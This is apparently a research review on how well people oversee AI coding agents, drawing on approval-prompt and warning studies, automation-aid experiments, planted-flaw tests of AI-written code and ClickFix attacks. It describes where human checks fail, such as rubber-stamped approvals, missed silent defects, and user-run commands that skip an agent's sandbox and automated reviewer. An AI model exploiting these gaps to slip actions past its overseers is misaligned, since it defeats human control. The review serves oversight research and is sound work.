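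A comparison within Chrome avoids that problem. The most common identity error made up 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates (proof of a site's identity that has passed its end date) made up 17.6%, and people clicked through them 57.4% of the time. People dismissed about half the warnings for the common error within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. It could equally mean that people had learned which error was usually a false alarm, because you can't tell from click-through rates and times whether a response was automatic or quick but sensible.

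Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt treat as more technically skilled on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's fake-site warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against a site that tricks someone into typing a password. Developers who supervise coding agents may be similarly overconfident.

The browser results show that a warning can keep working if it is rare and nearly always right. But most approval prompts appear many times in a session, nearly always for a harmless step, and interrupt work that the user has asked for. In these ways they are more like Chrome's identity warnings, which people mostly ignored, than the malware warnings.

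Skipping prompts stops being worthwhile when a few bad actions cause most of the damage. Suppose that 99 out of 100 dangerous commands cost the developer $30 each to put right, but the hundredth destroys a production database and costs $50,000. The average cost is then about $530, well above the $330 it takes to prevent one by reading. Yet a developer who has approved twenty dangerous commands has about an 82% chance of having seen only $30 mistakes, and would wrongly conclude from them that skipping prompts is fine. The developer may also be saving their own time while an employer or its customers bear the cost of the lost database. Skipping can then be rational for the developer even though it is a bad policy for the company.

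A more sensible rule would be to skip prompts that look harmless and read the ones that could do serious damage. Many developers say they do this.

### What developers say about their own attention

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and interviewed 18 others. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests.

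The interviews offer some evidence for all three explanations. One developer was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests, which could be habituation or a growing belief that the requests were safe. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. A third described not reading anything when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work. Developers also seem to take more care when the stakes are higher, as the rational account predicts. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 82.2% said they were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

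It is hard to know how far to believe the survey answers. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. The researchers did not observe them using an agent, and suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. The answers also vary with the question: 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

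People do not always exaggerate their attention, though. In the Android research, 17.5% of survey respondents said they had looked at permissions during a recent installation, and the researchers saw 17% of laboratory participants do so. The laboratory group had only 24 people, so the match could be luck. The survey question covered a single installation and listed permissions among several things a person might have looked at. When the researchers instead asked respondents whether they had ever cancelled an installation because of permissions, more than half said yes, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion. The developers' survey covered general habits, which leaves more room for people to describe how they would like to behave.

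Anthropic's result also makes the survey's 47.7% hard to take at face value. If nearly half of developers read every request carefully and recognise clearly dangerous commands, they should stop nearly half of them. The testers stopped 13.6%. The survey respondents may be more careful than paid testers, particularly with their own files at stake, but that would have to explain a very large gap.

Looking harder at risky requests, as 76.6% say they do, is a reasonable way to save effort, but it depends on noticing that a request is risky. A developer who barely glances at a prompt may miss that the command deletes something, and then has no reason to slow down. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were the kind that should have made people look harder, but most testers approved them.

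## Do people check more when they must carry out the step themselves?

Anthropic's testers could approve a dangerous command with a keypress, and most of them did. Perhaps fewer would have let it through if they had needed to run it themselves. Running a command takes longer than answering "yes", which leaves more time for second thoughts. It also involves the person more, especially if they have to retype the command and so look at every word. And it feels more like their own act, because a developer who deletes a table from their own terminal will find it harder to blame the agent than if they had only approved the deletion.

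Some developers already keep certain steps for themselves. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* would be "very, very extremely careful" about letting an agent install drivers or change system settings, and would probably do it themselves. Another described an agent asking to delete the whole C drive. This developer asks why a deletion is needed and, if there is a good reason, prefers to do it by hand.

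These developers may well be right to work this way, but their habits don't show that doing a step leads people to check it. Both were already worried about the action when they decided to do it themselves, and the second asks for the reason before starting. Other developers run a command themselves only because the agent lacks permission. They may not be worried about it, and may paste it in just to get on with the job.

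A direct test would give two groups the same proposals from the same agent, have one group approve them and the other carry them out, and compare how many bad proposals each group stopped. None of the coding-agent experiments described so far made that comparison, nor did any of the studies below. The closest is an experiment with a simulated spacecraft.

### Three ways to repair a space capsule

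Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system normally ran itself, but occasionally a fault in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a leaking or stuck-open valve, set off an alarm. The student then had to work out which of nine faults it was and order the matching repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student kept the capsule's air within safe limits by hand. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the student had to continue the manual work until they ordered the right one.

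The researchers randomly assigned 14 students to each of four groups. One group worked without help. The other three had an aid that displayed a diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. In the first of these three groups, the aid did nothing else. In the second, it also listed the actions to take, and the student carried them out, as in a user-executed step. In the third, the aid carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan, as an agent does after an approval prompt.

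Every student worked through five 40-minute blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then, in the fourth block, got one wrong. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. To check one, a student clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph to see its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged every click, so the researchers knew which readings each student had looked at.

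The table shows what happened when the aid was wrong.

| What the aid did | What was left to the student | Students who got the fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | Diagnosing the fault, choosing the actions and carrying them out | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Diagnosed the fault | Choosing the actions and carrying them out | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosed the fault and recommended actions | Carrying them out | 7 of 14 (50.0%) |
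| Diagnosed the fault and carried out the actions | Confirming first | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Students who had to carry out the recommended actions made slightly more errors than students who only had to confirm them, but the difference was only two people. The three aided groups did not differ significantly.

With groups this small, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Suppose that half of the people who only confirm a repair would follow a wrong diagnosis. A comparison of 14 people with 14 would reliably detect a benefit from making them do the work (four times out of five) only if it cut that share almost to zero, a fall of some 45 to 50 percentage points. A fall from 50% to 25% would still be useful, but detecting it as reliably would take nearly 60 people in each group. The result is compatible with anything from about 20 points fewer errors among people who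 carry out the actions to about 45 points more. A very large benefit from manual work is therefore unlikely, but a useful one remains possible.

Error rates seem to vary more between experiments than they did among the three aids, which is another reason not to read much into the difference between five errors and seven. Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment using only the aid that acted after confirmation. Of the 22 students who had seen it make 20 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones, 3 (14%) followed its first wrong one. In the first experiment, 5 of 14 (36%) did so with the same aid. In two earlier studies of students monitoring a life-support system with an automated aid, 21% and 75% followed a wrong diagnosis.

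The difference between students with and without an aid is much harder to attribute to chance. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked alone diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students without an aid had to consult the gauges to reach any diagnosis, whereas those with one could start from its answer, and nothing in the later work required them to check it. Even the students who chose and carried out all their own actions were often addressing the wrong fault. In the same way, a developer can carry out a deletion by hand and still delete a table that the billing job needs.

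(The aids were still useful. Aided students ordered the right repair first almost every time when the diagnosis was correct, compared with about 91% of the time for students working alone in the same blocks.)

If anything, people had more reason to check in this experiment than they do when most coding agents hand them a step. Students who carried out the repairs faced a demanding minute of work after each diagnosis, and more if the diagnosis was wrong, so they had good reason to check it first. Pasting a command takes only a couple of seconds, and the terminal may not show that the command is wrong.

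### What the manual work did change

Having to do the repair made students slower to act on a diagnosis. While the aids were working properly, students who had to carry out the repair themselves took about 28 seconds after the alarm to order the correct one, compared with 21 seconds for students who only had to confirm. They may have spent some of the extra time finding the repair in a menu rather than checking.

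The click records are better evidence. In all three groups, students consulted more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. For the most complex faults, though, they also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded to tell two possible faults apart. On these faults, students who only confirmed repairs completed significantly fewer of the necessary steps than students who carried repairs out. They mostly looked at the readings but skipped the hands-on tests. Manzey and colleagues connect this with the group never having to operate the controls after ordering a repair, which seems to have discouraged them from operating the controls beforehand too.

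This is probably the best evidence for making people carry out steps themselves. Similarly, developers who spend the day in a terminal could well be more willing to run a quick query to see when a program last used a table than those who spend the day answering prompts. But when the diagnosis was wrong, the students who did the repairs were still misled about as often as the others, and many of those who erred had looked at all the right readings.

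Carrying out repairs by hand also helped students keep their skill at controlling the system, though the effect was weak. In the final block, students worked without their aids, and the researchers compared how long the oxygen level stayed outside its safe range with the first block. Students who had done the repairs by hand had improved considerably, while those who had only confirmed them had got slightly worse. Because of technical problems, the oxygen data were missing for four of the 28 students who did manual repairs. All the students remained as good at diagnosing faults as before, whichever aid they had used.

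Whether carrying out a step preserves a person's skill therefore depends on what the step involves. Holding a capsule's air supply steady for a minute takes skill, and the students got better at it by doing it. A developer who pastes in a database command the agent wrote doesn't practice working out which command to use, which is the skill they would need to spot a bad command or manage without the agent.

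### When doing less left more time to check

An earlier experiment with a version of the same simulator suggests the opposite. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three kinds of help. The first was a computerised guide to finding faults. The second diagnosed the fault and advised the operator, who then carried out the recovery. The third diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery itself, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In 10% of the trials, the help failed completely and the operator had to manage without it.

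The most automated aid left people better prepared for these failures, which the researchers had not expected. Operators who were used to carrying out the advice themselves slowed down more in identifying faults than operators whose aid did the recovery for them. Judging by the information they looked at, operators who were free of the recovery work had used the time to assess the fault, which may explain the difference.

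People may check a step less when they carry it out themselves, because doing it takes up some of their limited attention. A developer who is busy copying a command, correcting a file path and dealing with an error message may think less about whether the command is a good idea than one who only has to decide.

This result is not enough to conclude that approval prompts produce more checking than user-executed steps. As Manzey and colleagues point out, the most automated aid in the older experiment always waited a fixed interval for a veto before acting. Operators gained nothing by agreeing quickly and could use the wait to look at the gauges. Practice effects were also strong, which makes the aids harder to compare. In the later experiment, confirming the repair started it immediately, and students who had that option spent less time checking than those who received only a diagnosis.

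Working with a coding agent is more like the later experiment, since the agent waits for the developer to answer and a fast "yes" lets the work continue. The reward for answering quickly may affect checking more than who carries out the step does. This guess fits both results, but neither experiment varied that reward on purpose.

The kind of failure also matters, because an operator knows something is wrong when help disappears, but a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one. Lorenz and colleagues measured how people coped with losing help, while an approval prompt is supposed to protect against wrong recommendations.

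### Who chose the action

Perhaps what matters is who decides what to do, not what the two experiments varied. Two researchers from the 2012 experiment later worked on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including their own, on how the degree of automation affects people. More automation generally went with better results while everything was working, but with worse results when the automation broke down and people had to take over. Those worse results appeared most likely when a machine went beyond analysing the situation to selecting the action.

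The critical boundary in Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage scheme therefore falls between analysis and action selection. People seem to stay more familiar with a situation when they choose the action themselves than when the choice is made for them. If that is right, handing back only the implementation doesn't preserve this familiarity, so a person who runs a command the agent chose has the same problem as one who only approves it.

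The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which is −1 when more automation always goes with worse performance and 0 when there is no relationship. The average correlation was −0.34 across the nine experiments that tested how people coped after a breakdown, and −0.90 among experiments that crossed the boundary.

However, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by members of the same research group. One is the space-capsule experiment, in which students lost skill only when the aid also carried out the repair. Those who performed the recommended actions themselves did as well as those who received only a diagnosis. The loss of skill in that experiment therefore appeared one stage later than the supposed boundary, which is a point in favour of manual work. The meta-analysis itself recommends keeping people involved in both choosing and implementing actions wherever they may have to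 take over.

Experiments in which the advice was wrong support the boundary better and are closer to the problem of a bad command. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated landing approaches, most of them with ice forming on the aircraft. Ice on the wings calls for a different response from ice on the tailplane, and pilots must quickly work out which it is. Nine pilots had no help, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed how to respond. The displays were right about 70% of the time.

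Pilots stalled the aircraft 30% of the time without a display, 18% of the time with an accurate one, and 89% of the time with an inaccurate one. Accurate information helped and inaccurate information hurt in both groups. Wrong information was especially harmful to pilots whose display gave instructions. Many of them followed the instructions even though the simulator shook as a real aircraft would, and they should have recognized from the shaking that the display was wrong.

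These pilots carried out the recommended action themselves. They were flying a moving simulator in which a mistake could cause a stall, so the action should have felt like their own. Bad advice still misled them, more when it was about what to do than when it was about what was happening. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of that difference is uncertain. The pilots were also under far more time pressure than someone reviewing a command that can wait.

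Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with simulated military command decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues, all the aids in that study improved decisions when the advice was right and made decisions less accurate when it was wrong. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one option as the best.

The space-capsule experiment fits this pattern only loosely. Students who received recommended actions made one more error than students who received only a diagnosis, a difference too small to support a conclusion either way. Leaving the choice of action to a person can protect them only if the information they rely on is correct, and in this experiment every aided student received the mistaken diagnosis.

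A coding agent that worked like the less harmful ice display would report that it found no use of the old table in the application's code and hasn't looked at the scheduled jobs. The developer would then decide what to do about the table. Agents that hand back a step almost never do this. They supply a finished command, which recommends one specific option whether the developer runs it by clicking or pasting.

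### Doing the whole task by hand

The comparisons so far have been between people who carried out more or less of a plan that a machine had helped to make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead compared people doing whole tasks themselves with people overseeing an agent. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design feature, known as a dark pattern, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or an extra item added to the shopping basket without asking. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight. When overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent at work and could let it continue or reject its actions by skipping the task.

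If personal involvement made people careful, participants should have done better on the tasks they did with their own hands. In fact they avoided about 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Overseers did better on 10 of the 16 websites, equally well on four and worse on two. (The paper speaks of improvement on 14, which seems to include the ties.)

Much of this success was due to the agent. In an earlier round of tests, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself, and its overseers rarely needed to act on those. On the other five, it stopped and asked the user what to do. Overseers did worst on these five, which are the cases that matter for handing steps back.

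| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| A question worded to confuse | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to communicate or disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the individual rows are unreliable. Overall, though, people avoided about a third of these manipulations when they did the task themselves and about half when they oversaw the agent. Doing the task by hand did not make them look closely. Several participants said they scanned pages for anything that stood out, and others accepted having to register because so many websites require it. As with approval prompts, they had done similar things many times before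 and saw no reason to slow down.

Better attention does not explain the overseers' advantage either. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no sign that overseers noticed more. Some overseers looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said they had not even seen the others because the agent "clicked one for me".

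The overseers did often end the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the manipulation. Participants lost nothing by ending a task, since they were using invented personal details and didn't need the goods. Every website contained a manipulation, so we can't tell how often the same people would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong. With a deadline at work, they would probably have been slower to end the task.

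The experiment also can't isolate the effect of carrying out a step, because a person working alone also gathers the information and chooses the action. Doing that extra work should have helped people notice the manipulations, yet they missed most of the hardest ones. Students who did everything themselves in the space capsule nearly always found the fault, but finding it was part of their task and they had hours of training in how to do it. The people on the websites were trying to buy something or post a comment, which didn't require checking the page for tricks. Doing a task by hand seems to make people examine only what the task requires.

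To run a command, a developer only has to copy it correctly and have the right window open. A developer who retypes the command also has to read the name of the table, and might notice that it is the wrong one. But the developer can do either without finding out whether anything still uses the table.

### A test that somebody could run

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands could be adapted to settle most of this. Researchers could randomly assign testers to approve each command, paste it into a terminal or retype it, and plant one dangerous command in each session, with a safeguard to prevent damage. If 13.6% of the people who approve commands stop the dangerous one, about 140 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate, and Anthropic's study had more than a thousand testers.

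The researchers would also need to plant some commands that are visibly wrong, such as one that deletes the user's home folder, and others that look fine but are wrong because of something the agent overlooked. Retyping may well help people catch the first kind, since they miss those mainly through inattention. The space-capsule results give little reason to expect it to help with the second. The researchers should also count how many safe commands each group refuses or never runs, because people who find retyping tedious may stop more dangerous commands simply by running fewer commands overall.

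## What happens when people copy commands and code from an AI or a web page?

Programmers copied code from websites into their own software and pasted commands from forums into their terminals long before AI agents existed. This is the everyday form of the user-executed step, in which someone else chooses the action and the person only carries it out. The laboratory experiments on manual work were too small to show whether carrying out a step makes people check it. Copying happens on a far larger scale and leaves traces that researchers can count, though mostly when something has gone wrong.

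### Code from a question-and-answer site

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) measured how often insecure code from Stack Overflow ended up in published apps. Programmers use the site to answer each other's questions, often with a few lines of code to paste in. The researchers collected the 4,019 security-related snippets in its Android discussions, such as code for encrypting data or confirming a server's identity. Reviewers labelled 1,360 by hand as secure or insecure, and a model trained on those labels classified the rest. The researchers then searched 1.3 million Android apps for matching code.

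Of the apps studied, 15.4% contained security-related snippets. About 197,000 of those apps (97.9%) had at least one insecure snippet.

Some insecure snippets make an app accept any certificate a server presents, so an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as the real server. The app still connects and the data still arrives, so a developer who tests the code by running it will see nothing wrong.

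The 97.9% doesn't measure the share of developers who failed to check. It leaves out developers who read a snippet, saw the problem and looked elsewhere, because the snippet never reached their apps. Apps also share ready-made components, so one person's careless copying could put a snippet in thousands of apps whose developers never saw it. Fewer than a third of the snippets were insecure, so the figure probably reflects either a few very popular insecure snippets or apps that contained several snippets each.

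*A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) notes two further problems with Fischer and colleagues' count. They labelled a snippet insecure only if it was demonstrably so, which makes the count too low. But some apps may use an insecure snippet in a way that never exposes the weakness, which makes the count too high. Their study is good evidence that insecure copied code often reached the public, but much weaker evidence about how many people looked at it first.

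A developer today might paste the same code into a chatbot and hope it spots the flaw. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable code. The models warned about the vulnerability in only 12.6% to 40% of cases. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

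One of the questions shows how such a flaw can go unnoticed. A developer had written a short script to visit a list of web addresses and save the results, and asked why stray characters appeared at the end of each address. All three models explained the stray characters correctly, but none mentioned that the script also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check of a website's identity. The models addressed only what the developer had asked about. People in the experiment with manipulative websites similarly examined only what their task required.

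### Code from an AI assistant

Developers have even less reason to know what is in code that an assistant wrote for them. Sajadi and colleagues describe an early experiment, published by Perry and colleagues in 2023, in which people who used an AI assistant produced code with significantly more vulnerabilities and were more confident that it was secure.

Assistants have improved a lot since then, so the first result may no longer hold. The second matters more for checking, because people who believe their code is safe have little reason to examine it. Better assistants could easily make this worse. If the code is nearly always fine, developers will usually be right to feel confident and will get less practice at finding the exceptions.

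In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) planted security flaws in the code that people received from an assistant. The participants had experience in programming and cybersecurity. In one version of the experiment, 1 of 8 people noticed the flaws, and in the other, 3 of 13 did, for a total of 4 of 21, or 19%. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 40%.

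The detection rate of Anthropic's testers falls within that range, but finding a flaw in a program is a different task from refusing a plainly dangerous command. Also, 13 of the 21 participants said they "rarely" or "never" considered the risk of such sabotage. The counts don't show how many of the 17 who missed the flaws pasted the code in unread and how many read it and saw nothing wrong.

The survey figures that these papers cite show how many developers use ChatGPT, and so could paste in its code without reading it, but not how many do. Large surveys could in principle settle that question. Ryu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys, in which more than 80% of developers used ChatGPT for coding tasks. Sajadi and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 26,000 developers by the software company JetBrains, in which 77% used ChatGPT.

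Ryu and colleagues assume that the victims of their attack practise "vibe coding", meaning they trust and use generated code without checking it rigorously or understanding much about how it works. They consider this assumption consistent with the surveys, and it may be, but a developer who uses ChatGPT every day could still review every line.

If a survey asked developers directly whether they check code, they might overstate how carefully they read it, as they seem to have done in the survey about permission requests. The word "check" is also ambiguous. A developer who runs the script with `verify=False` and sees the pages arrive would probably say they had checked it. That test shows that the script works, but not whether an attacker could feed it false pages. A more informative survey would ask developers whether they read all of the last piece of code they pasted in, what they tested,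 and what would have made them reject it.

### Being talked into pasting a command

Criminals also exploit people's willingness to run what they are given. In a fraud called ClickFix, a web page persuades visitors to paste a command into their computer and run it, usually by presenting it as the fix for a technical problem. According to *Week 8* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the command in most cases installs an infostealer, a program that steals saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to their accounts.

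The fraud was first seen in early 2024 and spread quickly. ClickFix attacks rose by 517% in six months, according to data from the security company ESET reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025* (2025). They made up nearly 8% of all the attacks ESET blocked in the first half of 2025, second only to phishing. Cyber Daily's *ClickFix spear-phishing technique tops Q2 malware charts* (2026) reports that another security company, ReliaQuest, found ClickFix was the main way of getting malware into businesses between March and May 2026.

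Microsoft (2025) traced 28% of the breaches it investigated to phishing or social engineering, a category that includes ClickFix. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) reports that ClickFix alone accounted for 47% of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team dealt with an attacker's first entry into a system. The two percentages must describe different sets of cases, because within one set ClickFix couldn't have a larger share than the category it belongs to.

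It is less clear whether the fraud is still growing. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix*, a security company's regularly updated statistics page, ranked it first in the world in late October 2026 but showed a 31% fall from the previous period. A fall in one company's data over one period could easily be noise.

Government agencies have continued to report cases. The Swiss centre described a rise in reports in February 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) said in May that it knew of attacks on Australian networks since the start of the year. In September, the New Zealand government's Own Your Online issued an alert, *Social engineering scam ClickFix using websites to spread malware* (2026). The attacks target organisations as well as home users. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing ClickFix Campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, manufacturers and government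 bodies among the reported targets.

The fraud gives some reason to doubt that doing a step by hand makes people stop and think. Victims have to open a place to enter commands, paste the text in and press Enter. That effort may put many people off, but enough carry on for criminals to keep using the method.

### Why the computer doesn't step in

Criminals accept the extra effort because it gets them past protections that would stop an automatic attack. Antivirus software often blocks a malicious program that tries to download itself. NCSC explains that in a ClickFix attack, the user runs the download command with their own permissions, so many security tools raise no alert. The Australian centre says the method bypasses "some" preventive controls. For example, an employer can still restrict which scripts its staff may run, and that restriction applies whoever starts the script.

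The same gap exists when an honest agent prints a command for its user to paste. If the user runs it in an ordinary terminal, it normally bypasses both the agent's sandbox and any automated reviewer. The user's own check then has to replace those protections, though people may have assumed it only added to them.

Browser makers have begun to add a check at this point. Google Chrome now warns people who use its Enhanced Protection setting before they run a command of this kind, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands* (2026). The warning can help with commands that Chrome recognises as malicious, but it is unlikely to help with an agent's mistake, such as a command that deletes the wrong table.

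The official advice hardly relies on people's ability to judge a command. The Australian centre recommends eleven groups of measures, ten of them technical, such as restricting scripts and keeping offline backups. The eleventh is training staff never to run commands from websites or pop-ups. The Swiss centre also tells people never to paste in commands from a source they don't know. Neither centre suggests reading the command first, which is sensible because the Australian centre describes the commands as heavily obfuscated, so most people would learn nothing from reading one.

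A flat rule of this kind is easy to remember and needs no technical knowledge. The Swiss centre's justification, that a website would never legitimately ask someone to enter system commands, is somewhat too strong, because the makers of many programming tools publish installation commands for people to paste. The rule is even harder to apply to an AI assistant, which may give its user several legitimate commands in an afternoon. The user then has to judge each command, which the official advice is meant to make unnecessary. Users may also come to find it normal for a web page to ask them to run commands, though that is a guess.

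### The people nobody counts

ClickFix attacks show that many people will run a command they do not understand. The statistics don't show what share of people do so, because they count victims and attacks but leave out people who saw the page and closed it.

A count of infected computers doesn't show what share of people detected the fraud. Suppose a security team finds 100 infected computers. If 200 people saw the fraudulent page, half of them refused to run the command, but if 100,000 people saw it, 99.9% refused. The team's records would look the same whether the detection rate was poor or excellent. The method's popularity among criminals doesn't reveal the rate either, because a page that reaches a million people and fools one in a thousand still produces 1,000 infections, which may well be enough to justify the effort.

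The other figures have the same limitation. ESET counted attacks that its software blocked, so many of the people targeted may never have had to decide anything. Microsoft's percentages compare ClickFix with other ways of breaking in, so they would rise if companies got better at stopping the others. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of infostealer campaigns, starts from successful infections and groups them by the trick that worked. That is a good way to track criminals, but it leaves out people who avoided infection by being careful.

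Even a reliable figure for ClickFix would not apply to commands from an AI assistant. A ClickFix victim gets an unfamiliar request from a web page, and the command is always harmful. An assistant's user has asked for help, has probably had good results before, and usually gets a command that works. People might well run a larger share of an assistant's commands without reading them, but doing so would also harm them less.

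Companies that make coding agents could record how often users run the commands that an agent prints, at least when they run them inside the agent's own program. Like approval rates, that figure would not show whether people had checked the commands.

### What a command doesn't show

Even people who read a command carefully may be unable to tell what it will do. Consider this one, which only lists files and changes nothing:

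`ls "$OLD"/*`

`ls` is the instruction to list. `$OLD` is a variable, a name under which the terminal has stored some text, here the name of a folder. Before running the command, the terminal replaces `$OLD` with that text and the asterisk with the names of the items in that folder. The result depends on the stored text and on the current directory, which is the folder the terminal is working in.

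| Text stored in `OLD` | Current directory | What the command lists |
|---|---|---|
| `reports` | `/home/ana/work` | The reports in Ana's work folder |
| `reports` | `/home/ana/archive` | The reports in her archive |
| Nothing | Either one | The top level of the whole file system, including the contents of its folders |

In the last row, the folder name disappears and leaves only `/*`, which means everything at the top level. Listing it is harmless, but a deletion command built the same way would start deleting every file Ana has permission to delete.

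The command looks the same in all three cases. An expert would know about the danger but couldn't tell from the command alone whether it applied. Retyping the command wouldn't help either. Ana has to check in the terminal, where `echo "$OLD"` displays the stored text and `pwd` displays the current directory. This takes a few seconds if she knows to do it.

Handing the command back can even create the error. A variable usually belongs to one terminal session. An agent may set `OLD` to `reports` in its own session, test the command successfully there and give it to Ana to run. If nobody has set `OLD` in her terminal, the command will do something else when she pastes it in. The agent's report that the command worked would be true, but she would still need to run the two checks in the window where she will paste it.

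## Why do people who do check still miss errors?

Ana could run both checks, see a blank line where the folder name should be, and still paste in the deletion command. People sometimes look at the evidence against a step and go ahead anyway. More often, it seems, they run a different check that could not have revealed the error and feel reassured.

### Looking without detecting

In the space-capsule experiment, 18 students followed the aid's one wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues' click records show that only 7 had skipped any of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed, which plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

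While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, and the rest kept their usual pace. They may have slowed down because they had already noticed the problem, since a student who sees that a gauge disagrees with the diagnosis will naturally stop to study it. If so, telling people to spend longer on every check may achieve little.

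In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether students had taken in the readings they checked. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what they showed. Of 88 students, 11 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could not give a clear reason for following it.

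Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Four people are a very small sample to base a theory on, and the questions tested memory as well as attention. A student who had just agreed with the aid might have seen the low reading, forgotten it, and then filled in the value that fitted the aid's diagnosis. But only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings.

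This limits what an employer can learn from records of a reviewer's activity. An employer can use a log of opened files to identify reviewers who never looked at the evidence, but not to tell whether the others understood it or only opened it out of habit.

### Checks that could not have found the error

The students in the space capsule had learned in training which gauges to read for each fault, but a developer reviewing an agent's work has to decide what to check, and that is much of what makes the review difficult.

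In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit each task. Participants could not see what was in these checks, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

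In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The researchers also traced how far participants got with the 43 they missed.

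| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 misses, participants did more checking than they had to. They usually still missed the mistake because their check had no bearing on it. In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and a test with a cancelled charge would look fine. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero but wouldn't be.

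That was the easiest defect, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In the hardest task, the code merged two classes when one began just as the other ended, and only 1 of 12 people fixed that. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Only five of the 43 misses were cases of looking without detecting in the strict sense, compared with 11 of 18 in the space capsule. The difference makes sense because the students had already learned in training where to look. Most developers who approve an agent's command, like the programmers, have not been told where to look. A developer who has to approve the deletion of an old table might search the application's code for the table's name, find nothing, and feel reassured. But this check would miss a monthly billing job that uses the table from a separate script.

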